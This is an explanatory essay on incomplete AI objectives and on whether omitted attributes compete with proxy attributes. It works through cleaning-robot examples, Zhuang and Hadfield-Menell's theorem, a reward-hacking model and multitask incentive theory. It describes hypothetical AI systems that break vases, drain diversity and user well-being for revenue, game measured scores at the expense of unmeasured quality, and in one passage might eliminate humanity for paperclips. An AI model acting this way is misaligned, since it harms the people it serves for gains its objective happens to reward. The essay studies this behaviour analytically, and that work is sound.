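# Do Omitted Attributes Compete with Proxy Attributes for the Same Resources?

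## What does it mean for two attributes to compete?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system built to optimise needs an objective, usually a numerical score that it tries to make as high as possible. Designers rarely manage to put everything they care about into the score, and AI safety researchers call an objective incomplete if it leaves some of these things out. A common argument is that whatever is left out will suffer, because it needs some of the same time, energy and materials that the system will put into what the score counts. This argument depends on the two sides competing. That assumption is plausible in many cases and false in others, and it is easy to accept too quickly because the word "compete" covers several different relations between goods.

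Suppose a household cleaning robot is rewarded for the area of floor it cleans. Its owner wants clean floors, a quiet evening and unbroken vases, but the reward has no term for the last two. Clean floors, quiet and unbroken vases are attributes, which are features of the world that people value and that can take higher or lower levels. The reward is the proxy objective because it stands in for everything the owner wants. Cleaned floor area is the proxy attribute, and quiet and unbroken vases are omitted attributes.

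*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a survey of accidents in machine learning, uses a similar robot as its running example. The robot is a fictional office cleaner that might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The designer could penalise broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to foresee and penalise every such disruption.

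Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a much-quoted general statement of the worry in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*. Such a system, he writes, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

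Russell's statement is more careful than many repetitions of it. It includes "often" and "may", and it leaves open whether an extreme value is high or low. Optimisation pushes an omitted variable only if something links that variable to the objective, and the link can push it up or down. Nothing links the colour of the curtains to the robot's objective, so the score is the same whatever the colour. The conclusion that people lose needs a further assumption, that raising the proxy attribute lowers the omitted one, and the usual reason given for it is that the two compete for resources. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objects that Russell's statement is not obviously true. The post grants that the statement probably holds when optimisation drives the rewarded variables to values that would not occur naturally,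 but suggests that it might not when those variables need only reach plausible levels.

### Feasible set, frontier and slack

Suppose that the evening lasts 120 minutes, that the home is quiet only while the robot's motor is off, and that the robot cleans one square metre a minute if it never crosses the same spot twice. If *A* is the number of square metres cleaned, counting each once, and *Q* is the number of quiet minutes, then *A* + *Q* can be at most 120, and *A* can't exceed the floor's area.

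The pairs of *A* and *Q* that satisfy both conditions form the feasible set, which is every combination of attribute levels achievable with the available resources and techniques. On a graph with floor area along the bottom and quiet up the side, this set is a region under a line that slopes down from 120 quiet minutes and no cleaning. The sloping edge is the frontier, where neither attribute can rise unless the other falls.

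Now suppose the owner has an old robot that moves at random and runs on a timer for 80 minutes. Half the floor it crosses is already clean, so it cleans 40 square metres and leaves 40 minutes of quiet. These add up to 80, which is 40 short of 120. This shortfall is slack. There is slack when the current state lies inside the frontier, so both attributes could rise at once.

The owner replaces it with a robot that has a map, never cleans the same spot twice, and sets its own running time to clean as much floor as it can. When no dirty floor remains, it returns to its dock. How much quiet the owner gets depends on the size of the home.

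| Robot and home | Minutes running | Floor cleaned (m²) | Quiet minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old robot, any of these homes | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| New robot, 60 m² of floor | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| New robot, 80 m² of floor | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| New robot, 120 m² of floor | 120 | 120 | 0 |

### Three claims about competition

Saying that floor area and quiet compete could mean that both take time. We can call this the time claim. It is true for every home in the table, because a square metre takes a minute and so does a minute of quiet.

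A stronger claim is that once no slack remains, more of one attribute means less of the other. This claim is also true in every home. Along the sloping edge of the frontier, one more square metre means exactly one fewer minute of quiet.

According to the path claim, the system's actual route from the present state to the state where optimisation ends lowers the omitted attribute. This is true in the home with 120 square metres of floor, where the quiet disappears. It is false in the home with 60 square metres, because quiet rises from 40 minutes to 60, although the reward gives it no weight and minutes are as scarce as before. In general, the number of quiet minutes the new robot leaves is 120 minus the floor area in square metres, which is less than the old robot's 40 only if the home is larger than 80 square metres.

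Two features of the small home produce this result. The first is that the old robot was wasteful. If the owner had already been running the new robot on a 40-minute timer, the evening would have had 40 square metres of cleaning and 80 minutes of quiet, a point on the frontier. Letting the robot set its own running time would then have cut the quiet from 80 minutes to 60. The second is that the proxy attribute has a ceiling. The robot finishes the whole floor after an hour, and the rest of the evening is left over. Without that ceiling, the robot would have used all the slack for cleaning and then used up the quiet as well. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* draws roughly this distinction, since 60 square metres of clean floor is an ordinary thing to want in a home of that size.

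The cost claim is by far the easiest of the three to establish, since almost everything people value uses some resources. But an owner deciding whether to buy the robot needs to know whether the path claim is true. Inferring it from the cost claim takes two more premises, one about how much slack remains and one about how much further the proxy attribute can rise. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that arguments about catastrophe need the same care, because evidence for one step in a chain does not automatically support the whole chain.

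### Four ways for an omitted attribute to fall

Even when the omitted attribute does fall, a shortage of resources need not be the cause.

The clearest case is diversion, in which an input that sustained the omitted attribute goes to the proxy attribute instead. The large home becomes less quiet in this way, because the robot fills silent minutes with cleaning. Broken vases are often a result of diversion too. Suppose that steering around a vase takes two seconds, in which the robot could clean a thirtieth of a square metre. If the reward gives the vase no weight, that small gain is enough for the robot to break it, however much the owner loses. Amodei and colleagues likewise warn that an agent might cause major disruption for the sake of "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

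An omitted attribute can also be consumed as raw material for the proxy attribute. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) introduces its formal model of incomplete objectives with the story of Midas, who starves because his food turns into gold. Similarly, a garden robot rewarded for the amount of firewood it stacks might fell the tree that shaded the terrace. Consumption can be harder to undo than diversion. The owner can set aside the quiet minutes again tomorrow evening, but a new tree needs decades to grow.

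By-product harm occurs when producing one good damages another, even though the two do not share a scarce input. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a real case from Florida in which a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it continued its cycle. Spreading the mess did not help the robot clean, and no input passed from one use to another. The paper defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. It notes that they do not necessarily indicate a faulty objective, since a system can pursue a legitimate goal that agrees with its user's and still do damage because it has incomplete knowledge of its surroundings.

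By-product harm also occurs on a far larger scale. In an article in the NZ Herald, Russell likens the fossil fuel industry to an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising its profit. The article compares the task facing computer scientists with that of environmental economists, who use carbon taxes to put a price on negative externalities, the costs an activity imposes on people outside it. Amodei and colleagues draw the same parallel, but add that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Joint production can have such welcome by-products. A flock of sheep yields both wool and meat, so producing more of one brings more of the other.

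Lastly, two attributes can conflict because they depend on the same setting. For example, a house has one thermostat, but a person at a desk is comfortable at 21 degrees and a person in bed is comfortable at 17. A controller whose reward is the desk worker's comfort will hold the house at 21, and the sleeper will be too hot. Any temperature in between leaves both less comfortable than they could be. The two kinds of comfort conflict sharply, but they don't use up a shared resource, so a larger supply would not resolve the conflict.

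We can separate these cases by asking whether the loss could shrink if the input were more plentiful. If the evening lasted 180 minutes, the home with 120 square metres of floor could have all of it clean and still have an hour of quiet. A load of timber delivered to the gate could spare the tree, provided that stacking the timber was easier than felling the tree. A bigger battery would only have let the Florida robot spread the mess further, and free heating would not help the sleeper. Diversion and consumption are therefore competition for resources in the strict sense, while by-product harm and shared settings are not. A different technique, such as a sensor that recognises the mess, would help in Florida, and a second thermostat would help in the bedroom.

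The distinction is not perfectly clear, because sensors and thermostats cost money. Preventing a by-product harm uses part of a budget, so a question about technique becomes partly a question about resources. The test also does not apply to some inputs. The new robot's map is nonrival, meaning that one use of it leaves no less for other uses, so the same map can improve both cleaning and quiet.

### Indifference and protection

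In the home with 60 square metres of floor, quiet rose because the robot went back to its dock when it had finished. The reward did not require this. A robot without the docking rule could clean the floor in the first hour and keep circling over it for the second. It would earn the same 60 points, but the owner would get no quiet instead of an hour of it.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that when several points tie for the best value, the solution is a set of points, and the usual notation selects one of them. The objective gives no reason to prefer one over another, so in practice the choice depends on a software default, the order in which the program searches, or chance.

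A system in this position is indifferent to the omitted attribute, meaning its score stays the same whether the attribute rises or falls. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the others. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turns this idea into a test environment for learning agents, a small grid inspired by Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The reward depends only on the agent reaching its goal, so irreversible changes to the rest of the grid do not lower the agent's reward.

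Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a system can have dangerous effects without being conscious or hostile. They also stress that extra resources could become useful to it even if they are not part of its final goal, though this depends on the system and its constraints. A system that is indifferent to an attribute is not hostile to it, but indifference does not protect the attribute, because a small gain elsewhere can break a tie. Suppose that dust settles during the evening and that newly dusty floor counts again. If an hour of circling picks up even half a square metre more, circling earns 60.5 points against 60 for docking, and the robot will circle every night.

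An indifferent system is also more likely to damage an omitted attribute than to improve it. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people prefer. This argument is strong for a vase, which starts out whole and can only get worse, but weaker for the quiet in the example, which started at 40 minutes out of a possible 120 and could have risen a lot.

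Uncertainty about the world might restrain a system for a time. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence, disputes Russell's statement on the ground that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. It argues that a very capable agent would put off irreversible steps until it had learned more. One commenter replied that the essay never shows why the search for knowledge would not itself produce extreme values. As the essay concedes, this restraint is also a weak safeguard for people. Its imagined agent wants only paperclips and keeps its options open to serve that goal, so it might decide that storing human DNA made eliminating humanity reversible enough.

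Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, proposes machines that treat the true objective as uncertain and learn about it from human behaviour. He writes that such a robot will generally be "minimally invasive", to avoid changing attributes of the world whose value it does not know. It therefore has a reason to go around the vase even if nobody has ever mentioned vases to it. The robot whose reward counts only floor area has no such reason, and will leave the vase standing only if going through it saves no time.

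## What do models of incomplete objectives assume about resources?

Whether optimising one attribute lowers another depends on how much slack there is and how far the proxy attribute can still rise. In the best-known formal model of incomplete objectives, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell settle both with one assumption about the shape of the feasible set.

Models of incomplete objectives represent the state of the world as a list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), one for each attribute that people care about. Utility, *U*(*s*), measures how good the state is for people, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. A state is feasible, meaning physically possible, if the constraint function *C* satisfies *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. *C* is continuous, so small changes in the state produce only small changes in *C*. It is also strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising one attribute while holding the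 rest fixed always raises *C*. Each attribute *i* has a lower bound *b*ᵢ.

In this model, people can change the world only through a robot. They give it a proxy objective that depends on fewer than *L* attributes and increases with each of them. The robot starts from an initial state and moves gradually through feasible states, eventually bringing its proxy score arbitrarily close to the highest feasible score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot optimizes, so their theorem holds for any path that meets these conditions.

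In this notation there is slack wherever *C*(*s*) is below zero, and the frontier is the set of states where *C*(*s*) equals zero.

### Theorem 1 and the exchange property

According to their first theorem, if the world settles into a state *z*, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Since the robot optimises fully, no feasible state has a higher proxy score than *z*. The proof shows that if any omitted attribute were still above its bound, some feasible state would have a higher proxy score.

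1. Suppose that an omitted attribute *k* is above its lower bound at *z*. Lower it by an amount *ε* small enough to keep it above the bound. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy objective has no term for *k*.
2. Because *C* is strictly increasing, lowering *k* brings *C* below zero. Because *C* is continuous, some proxy attribute *j* can now rise by a small amount *δ* without taking *C* above zero. In symbols, *C*(*z* − *ε*eₖ) < *C*(*z*) ≤ 0, so *C*(*z* − *ε*eₖ + *δ*eⱼ) ≤ 0 for some *δ* > 0, where eₖ and eⱼ stand for one unit of *k* and one unit of *j*.
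3. The new state is feasible, and its proxy score is higher than that of *z*, because the proxy objective rises with *j*. This contradicts the choice of *z*, so *k* can't have been above its bound.

Line 2 is the exchange property, the condition that lowering an omitted attribute always allows some proxy attribute to increase. Lines 1 and 3 only define what it means for an objective to omit *k* and reward *j*. They would be true of almost any incomplete objective, so whether the theorem applies to a real system depends mainly on whether line 2 is true of it.

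Line 2 matters only on the frontier. If there were slack at *z*, the robot could raise *j* without changing *k*, so *z* would not have had the highest score.

The theorem applies to the cleaning robot in the larger home but not in the smaller one. With 120 square metres of floor, the constraint function is *C* = *A* + *Q* − 120, where *A* is the floor cleaned and *Q* is the number of quiet minutes. *C* is strictly increasing in both, so quiet falls to zero. With 60 square metres, once the floor is clean, giving up another quiet minute cleans no more floor and adds nothing to the score. No strictly increasing *C* can describe that home, which is why quiet could rise there from 40 minutes to 60.

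Where the exchange property holds, the omitted attributes end at their lower bounds regardless of slack, whether the robot started on the frontier or far inside it. Russell's informal warning left open which extreme value they would take, and the theorem shows that it is always the low one when *C* is strictly increasing.

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem implies nothing about how fast the decline happens without further assumptions about how the robot moves.

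It also doesn't follow that people are worse off, because the proof doesn't involve utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example with two attributes, *x* and *y*, where *x* + *y* can be at most 5, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy objective is *y* alone. Maximising the proxy drives *x* to its minimum, but this is also the best outcome for people, because a unit of *y* uses as much of the limit as a unit of *x* and adds twice as much utility.

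Showing that people end up worse off than they are today requires a premise about what they value. Neth proposes Actual Balance, the premise that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and that every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. In Neth's example, a university department that maximises its number of publications might gain by letting the significance of each paper slip a little, but if significance fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for it. The premise is plausible for many things people care about, but whether significance and publication count compete is a separate question.

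### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with an algorithm that ranks content for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the levels of these four attributes, and the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. This limit represents the users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy objective.

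The example begins with a chronological or random ranking that scores well on diversity and well-being. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each. The squares of these levels add up to 100, so there is no slack. The table shows what happens when a robot stays on the frontier and keeps revenue equal to engagement quality and diversity equal to well-being.

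| State | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Diversity and well-being fall from the first step, yet people's utility rises until all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain such gains by each attribute's sensitivity, the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up. Here the sensitivity of an attribute at level *s*ᵢ is 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so moving room from diversity to revenue raises people's utility. Once all four attributes are at 5, every sensitivity is 1/10 and any further move lowers people's utility, but the robot continues because its score is still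 rising.

The rate of exchange is worst between the last two rows, where the proxy score rises by 0.14 while diversity and well-being together fall by 2. The exchange property requires only that a sacrifice make some room, however little, and a robot that gives no weight to diversity will make the trade at any rate.

In the example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of the four attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually fell below its starting level in each case.

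They also show that if a robot must keep every omitted attribute at its initial level, a suitably chosen proxy score rises only when utility does. But with the starting levels in the table, this robot could not improve anything. Diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement quality already make the best use of the other 2. Utility would stay at 16 instead of rising to 20. Freezing the omitted attributes would leave room for progress if some units were unused or if the proxy attributes were badly balanced against each other.

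The example also has a technical limitation. It fits Theorem 1 only if the lower bounds are zero or higher, because the sum of squares in the constraint is strictly increasing only while all four attributes are non-negative. If diversity could go down to −5, lowering it from 0 to −1 would add 1 to the sum of squares and leave less room for revenue. The robot would stop lowering diversity at zero, well above the lower bound, and the theorem's conclusion would be false.

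Neth uses a constraint without this problem, 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, where *x* is happiness, *y* is beauty, and neither can fall below zero. People's utility is *x* + *y*, and the robot's proxy objective is happiness alone. The robot raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero. If both began at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both began at 2, utility rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, despite the loss of all beauty.

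When happiness and beauty both start at 2, slack allows happiness to rise to 4 without reducing beauty, which brings utility up to 6. Gaining the last quarter unit of happiness then requires giving up both units of beauty. Slack delays this loss, but a robot that optimises to the end will still cause it.

Even the delay depends on how the robot moves, because the basic model permits a robot that destroys beauty at the start for almost no gain in happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore define an "efficient" robot, which never enters a state if another feasible state scores at least as well, keeps every attribute at least as close to its initial level, and keeps at least one closer. An efficient robot does not lower beauty while slack remains, because it could restore some beauty and keep its score.

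For the same reason, it never raises an omitted attribute above its initial level. That version of the model therefore excludes cases where optimizing the proxy improves an omitted attribute as a side effect.

### Does the model rule out efficiency gains?

The machine learning conference NeurIPS published the reviews of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper. One reviewer wrote that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and that a hasty reader might think more was happening than was. In the reviewer's plain restatement of Theorem 1, an optimal agent will move as far as possible in one direction if doing so always increases what it can gain by moving in others. Stated this way, the conclusion is hardly more than the premise, and the only substantial question is whether the premise is true. The reviewer still saw value in turning the intuition into a theorem, and raised the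 paper's score after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed to simplify the utility function and the constraint.

Another reviewer objected that the model assumes an agent with general abilities, whereas engineers build real systems for specific tasks. This matters for the exchange property because a physically possible exchange is relevant only if the system can carry it out. A ranking algorithm can give up diversity for revenue because it controls what appears on the screen, but it cannot turn a nearby forest into revenue, even if someone else can.

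A more sweeping objection comes from a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023), a LessWrong forum post about how far to optimise a flawed measurement. The critic called the theorem extremely unsurprising and perhaps misleading. The critic agreed that on the frontier, improving one thing always makes another worse, but took the model to imply that this is true everywhere. The critic gave the example of a person who sleeps on the floor for no reason and is tired and miserable all day. Going back to bed makes this person's life better in every respect. The critic argued that the model excludes all such efficiency gains, as well as deals that benefit both sides, such as negotiations that prevent a war.

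Taken literally, this is wrong. A state is feasible if *C*(*s*) is zero or less, and when it is less than zero, several attributes can rise together. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty can both rise from 2 to about 3.3. The person on the floor is also well inside the frontier, and going to bed moves them towards it.

Theorem 1 depends only on which states are feasible, and many different functions can define the same feasible states. Away from the frontier, the value of *C* therefore does not have to correspond to any real use of resources. Neth calls *C* a cost function, so it is easy to mistake it for a measure of the resources a state uses. If it were one, a strictly increasing *C* would imply that a comfortable night in bed must use more resources than a miserable night on the floor, which is absurd if the bed is already there.

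The assumption does exclude a narrower kind of attribute, one that can rise on the frontier without lowering any other. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot likes parallel stripes in the carpet, and cleaning in straight rows takes exactly as long as cleaning in any other order. Giving up the stripes would not free any time for cleaning, so the robot has no reason to remove them, and Theorem 1's conclusion that they would vanish does not apply. The critic was right that the model leaves out goods of this kind.

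Another commenter defended the assumption on physical grounds, arguing that every increase in something people value uses some resources, since even irreversible computation requires a minimum amount of energy. Even if this is true of the stripes, a claim about what an attribute uses when it rises is weaker than the exchange property, which concerns what a proxy attribute gains when that attribute falls.

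Sacrificing an attribute does not always release the resources used to produce it. Whitewashing a mural, for example, does not recover the energy used to paint it. Even when a sacrifice does release a resource, the proxy attribute may have no use for it. Suppose a robot has a 120-minute evening to clean a home with 200 square metres of floor, and the household may use 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The robot takes one minute and 0.01 kilowatt-hours to clean a square metre, and a garden lamp uses 3 kilowatt-hours over the evening. The robot runs for all 120 minutes and uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours. Switching off the lamp would save 3 kilowatt-hours, but the robot would have no time left to use them, so it would clean no more floor even though cleaning and lighting both use electricity.

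The exchange property would hold again if the owner could sell the spare electricity and use the money to rent a second robot. So the property is most plausible where a flexible resource, such as money or computing time, can turn a saving in one place into a gain in another. The physical argument does not establish the property where inputs are specialised.

The forum exchange ended in partial agreement. After the critic explained the bed example, the second commenter accepted that assuming a non-zero cost is very different from assuming that mutual gains are impossible.

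### A fixed budget of effort

The recommender algorithm in the first model rearranges a world that already contains diversity and well-being. Many AI systems instead make something new, such as an essay or a computer program, whose qualities do not exist until the system has worked on them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint by Wang and Huang (2026), models this situation to study reward hacking, in which an AI system gets high scores without achieving what its designers wanted. It adapts a model of employment by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom.

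In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget *B* of effort, such as computation, among *N* qualities of its output. Effort *e*ᵢ spent on quality *i* produces a level *q*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ), where *g*ᵢ is that quality's production function. Zero effort produces zero quality, and more effort produces more quality with diminishing returns. The designers value the output at the sum of *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the importance of quality *i*, but their evaluation covers only *K* of the *N* qualities.

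The agent behaves as if it were maximising a similar sum with different weights. These weights depend on *λ*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The remainder, 1 − *λ*, reflects how far training has instilled the designers' actual aims. An unmeasured quality has weight (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ, and a measured one has weight *λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the reward the evaluation attaches to it.

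Wang and Huang conclude that the agent puts less effort into every unmeasured quality than the designers would choose with the same budget, provided that every quality receives some effort in both cases. The proof compares marginal returns, meaning the value of one more unit of effort. When a budget is divided in the best way, marginal returns are equal across qualities, since otherwise moving some effort would improve the result. Suppose the agent spent at least as much on some unmeasured quality as the designers would. Because unmeasured qualities have the lowest weights relative to their true importance, the agent's marginal return there would be comparatively low. To bring its other marginal returns down to the same level, the agent would have to spend at least as much as the designers on every other unmeasured quality and strictly more on every measured one. Its total effort would then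 exceed the budget, which is impossible.

Suppose an AI system has 100 units of computation to divide between the accuracy of an answer, which the evaluation measures, and its coherence, which the evaluation omits. Each quality equals the square root of the units spent on it. The designers give both qualities a weight of 1, so they would spend 50 units on each. If the reward weight on accuracy is also 1 and *λ* is one half, the agent gives accuracy a weight of 1 and coherence a weight of one half. It then spends 80 units on accuracy and 20 on coherence, which lowers the total value to the designers from about 14.1 to 13.4.

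Wang and Huang also state that a measured quality receives too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true importance. The same example contradicts this. With a reward weight of 0.9 on accuracy, the agent still spends about 78 units on it, more than the 50 the designers would choose. The effort the agent withholds from coherence must go to accuracy, the only other use for it.

The two models are closely related. If quality is the square root of effort, then effort is the square of quality, so with a budget of 100 units, the squares of the qualities can add up to at most 100. This is the constraint from the recommender example. More generally, the total effort needed to reach a given set of qualities rises with each of them, so the feasible set in Wang and Huang's model satisfies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption about *C*. The exchange property holds because moving a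 unit of effort from coherence to accuracy always increases accuracy.

Wang and Huang's exchange property requires both finite computation and a separate production function for each quality. They say no alignment researcher should deny their basic assumptions, and it is hard to deny that computation is finite. They introduce the separate production functions as a description of technology, not as an axiom. This assumption is much easier to dispute, since the same reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

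They briefly discuss the case where one kind of effort improves several qualities. Unmeasured qualities can then "free-ride" on the effort that goes into measured ones, they write. They argue that this weakens the distortion without removing it, as long as some unmeasured qualities are imperfectly correlated with all the measured ones. They do not prove this claim, and their earlier proof does not cover it because that proof relies on each unit of effort serving only one quality.

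Small changes to the example suggest that the claim is too strong. Suppose each unit of effort spent on accuracy also improves coherence as much as a fifth of a unit spent on coherence directly. The agent still neglects coherence, but the loss to the designers shrinks from about 0.73 to 0.53, as Wang and Huang would expect. If the overlap is half a unit, the designers would also spend all 100 units on accuracy, because that effort helps coherence enough that moving some of it to coherence would bring no overall gain. The agent makes the same choice, so the distortion disappears even though the overlap is far from complete.

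### Draining and under-supply

The two models use different baselines for harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the final state with the robot's starting state. Content diversity and community well-being were good before the ranking algorithm began to optimise, and the algorithm reduced both. Wang and Huang's model has no initial stock of quality. They compare what the agent produces with the best it could have produced on the same budget, so the harm is under-supply. In the example with separate production functions, coherence reaches about 4.5 when it could have reached 7.1.

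An omitted attribute can therefore be under-supplied even when everyone is better off than they would be without the system. A somewhat incoherent answer, for example, may still be much better than no answer. Switching off the ranking algorithm would protect whatever diversity remained, but switching off the system that answers questions would leave the person who asked with neither accuracy nor coherence.

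The effect is also more severe in Theorem 1, where an omitted attribute falls to its lower bound because the proxy objective gives it no weight. In Wang and Huang's model, an unmeasured quality keeps some weight as long as *λ* is below 1, so it can receive some effort. With *λ* at 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, coherence would get about one unit out of 100, and its share approaches zero as *λ* approaches 1.

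Draining is easier to detect than under-supply if someone measured the attribute before the system was deployed. For example, a platform with old records can check whether its content has become less diverse. Detecting under-supply requires estimating what the agent could have achieved by dividing the same effort differently, which past records don't show.

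## Does rewarding measured work draw effort away from unmeasured work?

In the theory of employment that Wang and Huang adapted, whether tasks compete depends on a single quantity that can be positive, zero or negative. Health services have since paid doctors extra for some parts of their work and not others, which has produced evidence on the sign of that quantity.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought the money would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill the basic skills on the test. Both could be right, since pay can change how much effort people make as well as where they direct it. The basic skills, which the test measures, correspond to a proxy attribute,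 and creative thinking, which it doesn't measure, corresponds to an omitted attribute.

### Substitutes and complements in cost

In the two-task version of the model, a teacher puts effort *t*₁ into basic skills and *t*₂ into higher-order thinking. The school pays her *α* for each unit of *t*₁ and nothing extra for *t*₂. Her effort has a personal cost, *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the marginal costs of adding a little more *t*₁ or *t*₂. She adds effort to basic skills until the marginal cost equals the pay, so *C*₁ = *α*. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some thinking skills without being paid to. If *C* counts the satisfaction she gets from this as a negative cost, she teaches thinking skills up to the point where *C*₂ = 0.

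*C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises with the teacher's effort on that task, and *C*₁₂ is the rate at which it changes with her effort on the other task. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes in cost. For example, an evening of marking practice tests may leave the teacher too tired to plan a debate. If *C*₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements in cost, as when finding out why a pupil gets fractions wrong makes it easier to teach that pupil to reason.

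Now the school raises *α* slightly. Both of the teacher's conditions must still hold after she adjusts, which gives two equations:

*C*₁₁d*t*₁ + *C*₁₂d*t*₂ = d*α*

*C*₁₂d*t*₁ + *C*₂₂d*t*₂ = 0

According to the second equation, each extra unit of measured effort changes unmeasured effort by −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. Solving the two together gives the response of unmeasured effort to the reward:

d*t*₂/d*α* = −*C*₁₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²)

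The model assumes that the costs of effort rise steeply enough to make the denominator positive, so the response has the opposite sign from *C*₁₂. Unmeasured work falls if the tasks are substitutes in cost and rises if they are complements.

For example, suppose the teacher's cost of effort is ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + *c* · *t*₁*t*₂, so that *C*₁₂ = *c*, and she gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of *t*₂. The table shows how she responds when the school raises the reward for basic skills from 1 to 1.5.

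| Value of *c* | Measured effort, before and after | Unmeasured effort, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| 0 (independent) | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 |
| −0.5 (complements) | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 |

The reward, the satisfaction and how much each task tires the teacher on its own are the same in all three rows. Both tasks take effort in every row, but rewarding one reduces effort on the other only in the first row.

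Even there, the teacher's total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so she is not dividing a fixed budget. Basic skills gain twice as much effort as thinking skills lose. An employer who looked only at test scores would miss the loss in thinking skills.

### The best reward for the measured task

The employer has to weigh the extra measured work against whatever happens to the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward for the case where the second task can't be measured at all:

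*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The numerator is the full value of one more unit of measured effort, which is *B*₁ plus the value of the resulting change of −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ in unmeasured effort. The denominator accounts for risk, where the variance *σ*₁² represents the luck in test scores and *r* is the worker's dislike of an uncertain income. The best reward is lower when the test is noisier or the worker is more cautious.

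If each unit of either task is worth 2 to the school and risk does not matter, the best reward in the example is 2 − 2*c*, which is 1 when the tasks are substitutes, 2 when they are independent and 3 when they are complements. Setting *rσ*₁² to 1 lowers these rewards to about 0.57, 1 and 1.71 but keeps their order. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if the tasks are substitutes and the unmeasured one matters enough, the best reward can be negative for a task the employer values.

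They also point out that the formula includes the cross-effect in cost, *C*₁₂, but not the cross-effect in value, *B*₁₂. A school might believe that basic skills are nearly useless to a child who can't reason with them, which would make basic skills and reasoning strong complements in value. This belief can affect the sizes of *B*₁ and *B*₂, and so the reward the school should choose. It doesn't affect how the teacher responds to a given reward, because she responds to her own pay and her own costs. So the fact that two goods are complements for the people who benefit from them is no evidence that an agent rewarded for one will supply the other.

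### One pool of attention

For most of their applications, Holmstrom and Milgrom narrow the model to a case where the agent's cost depends only on total effort, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). Attention is then a single pool, and the next unit has the same cost whichever task it goes to. They note that under this form, raising the reward for one task always draws some attention away from the others. In this special case they assume competition between tasks, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did.

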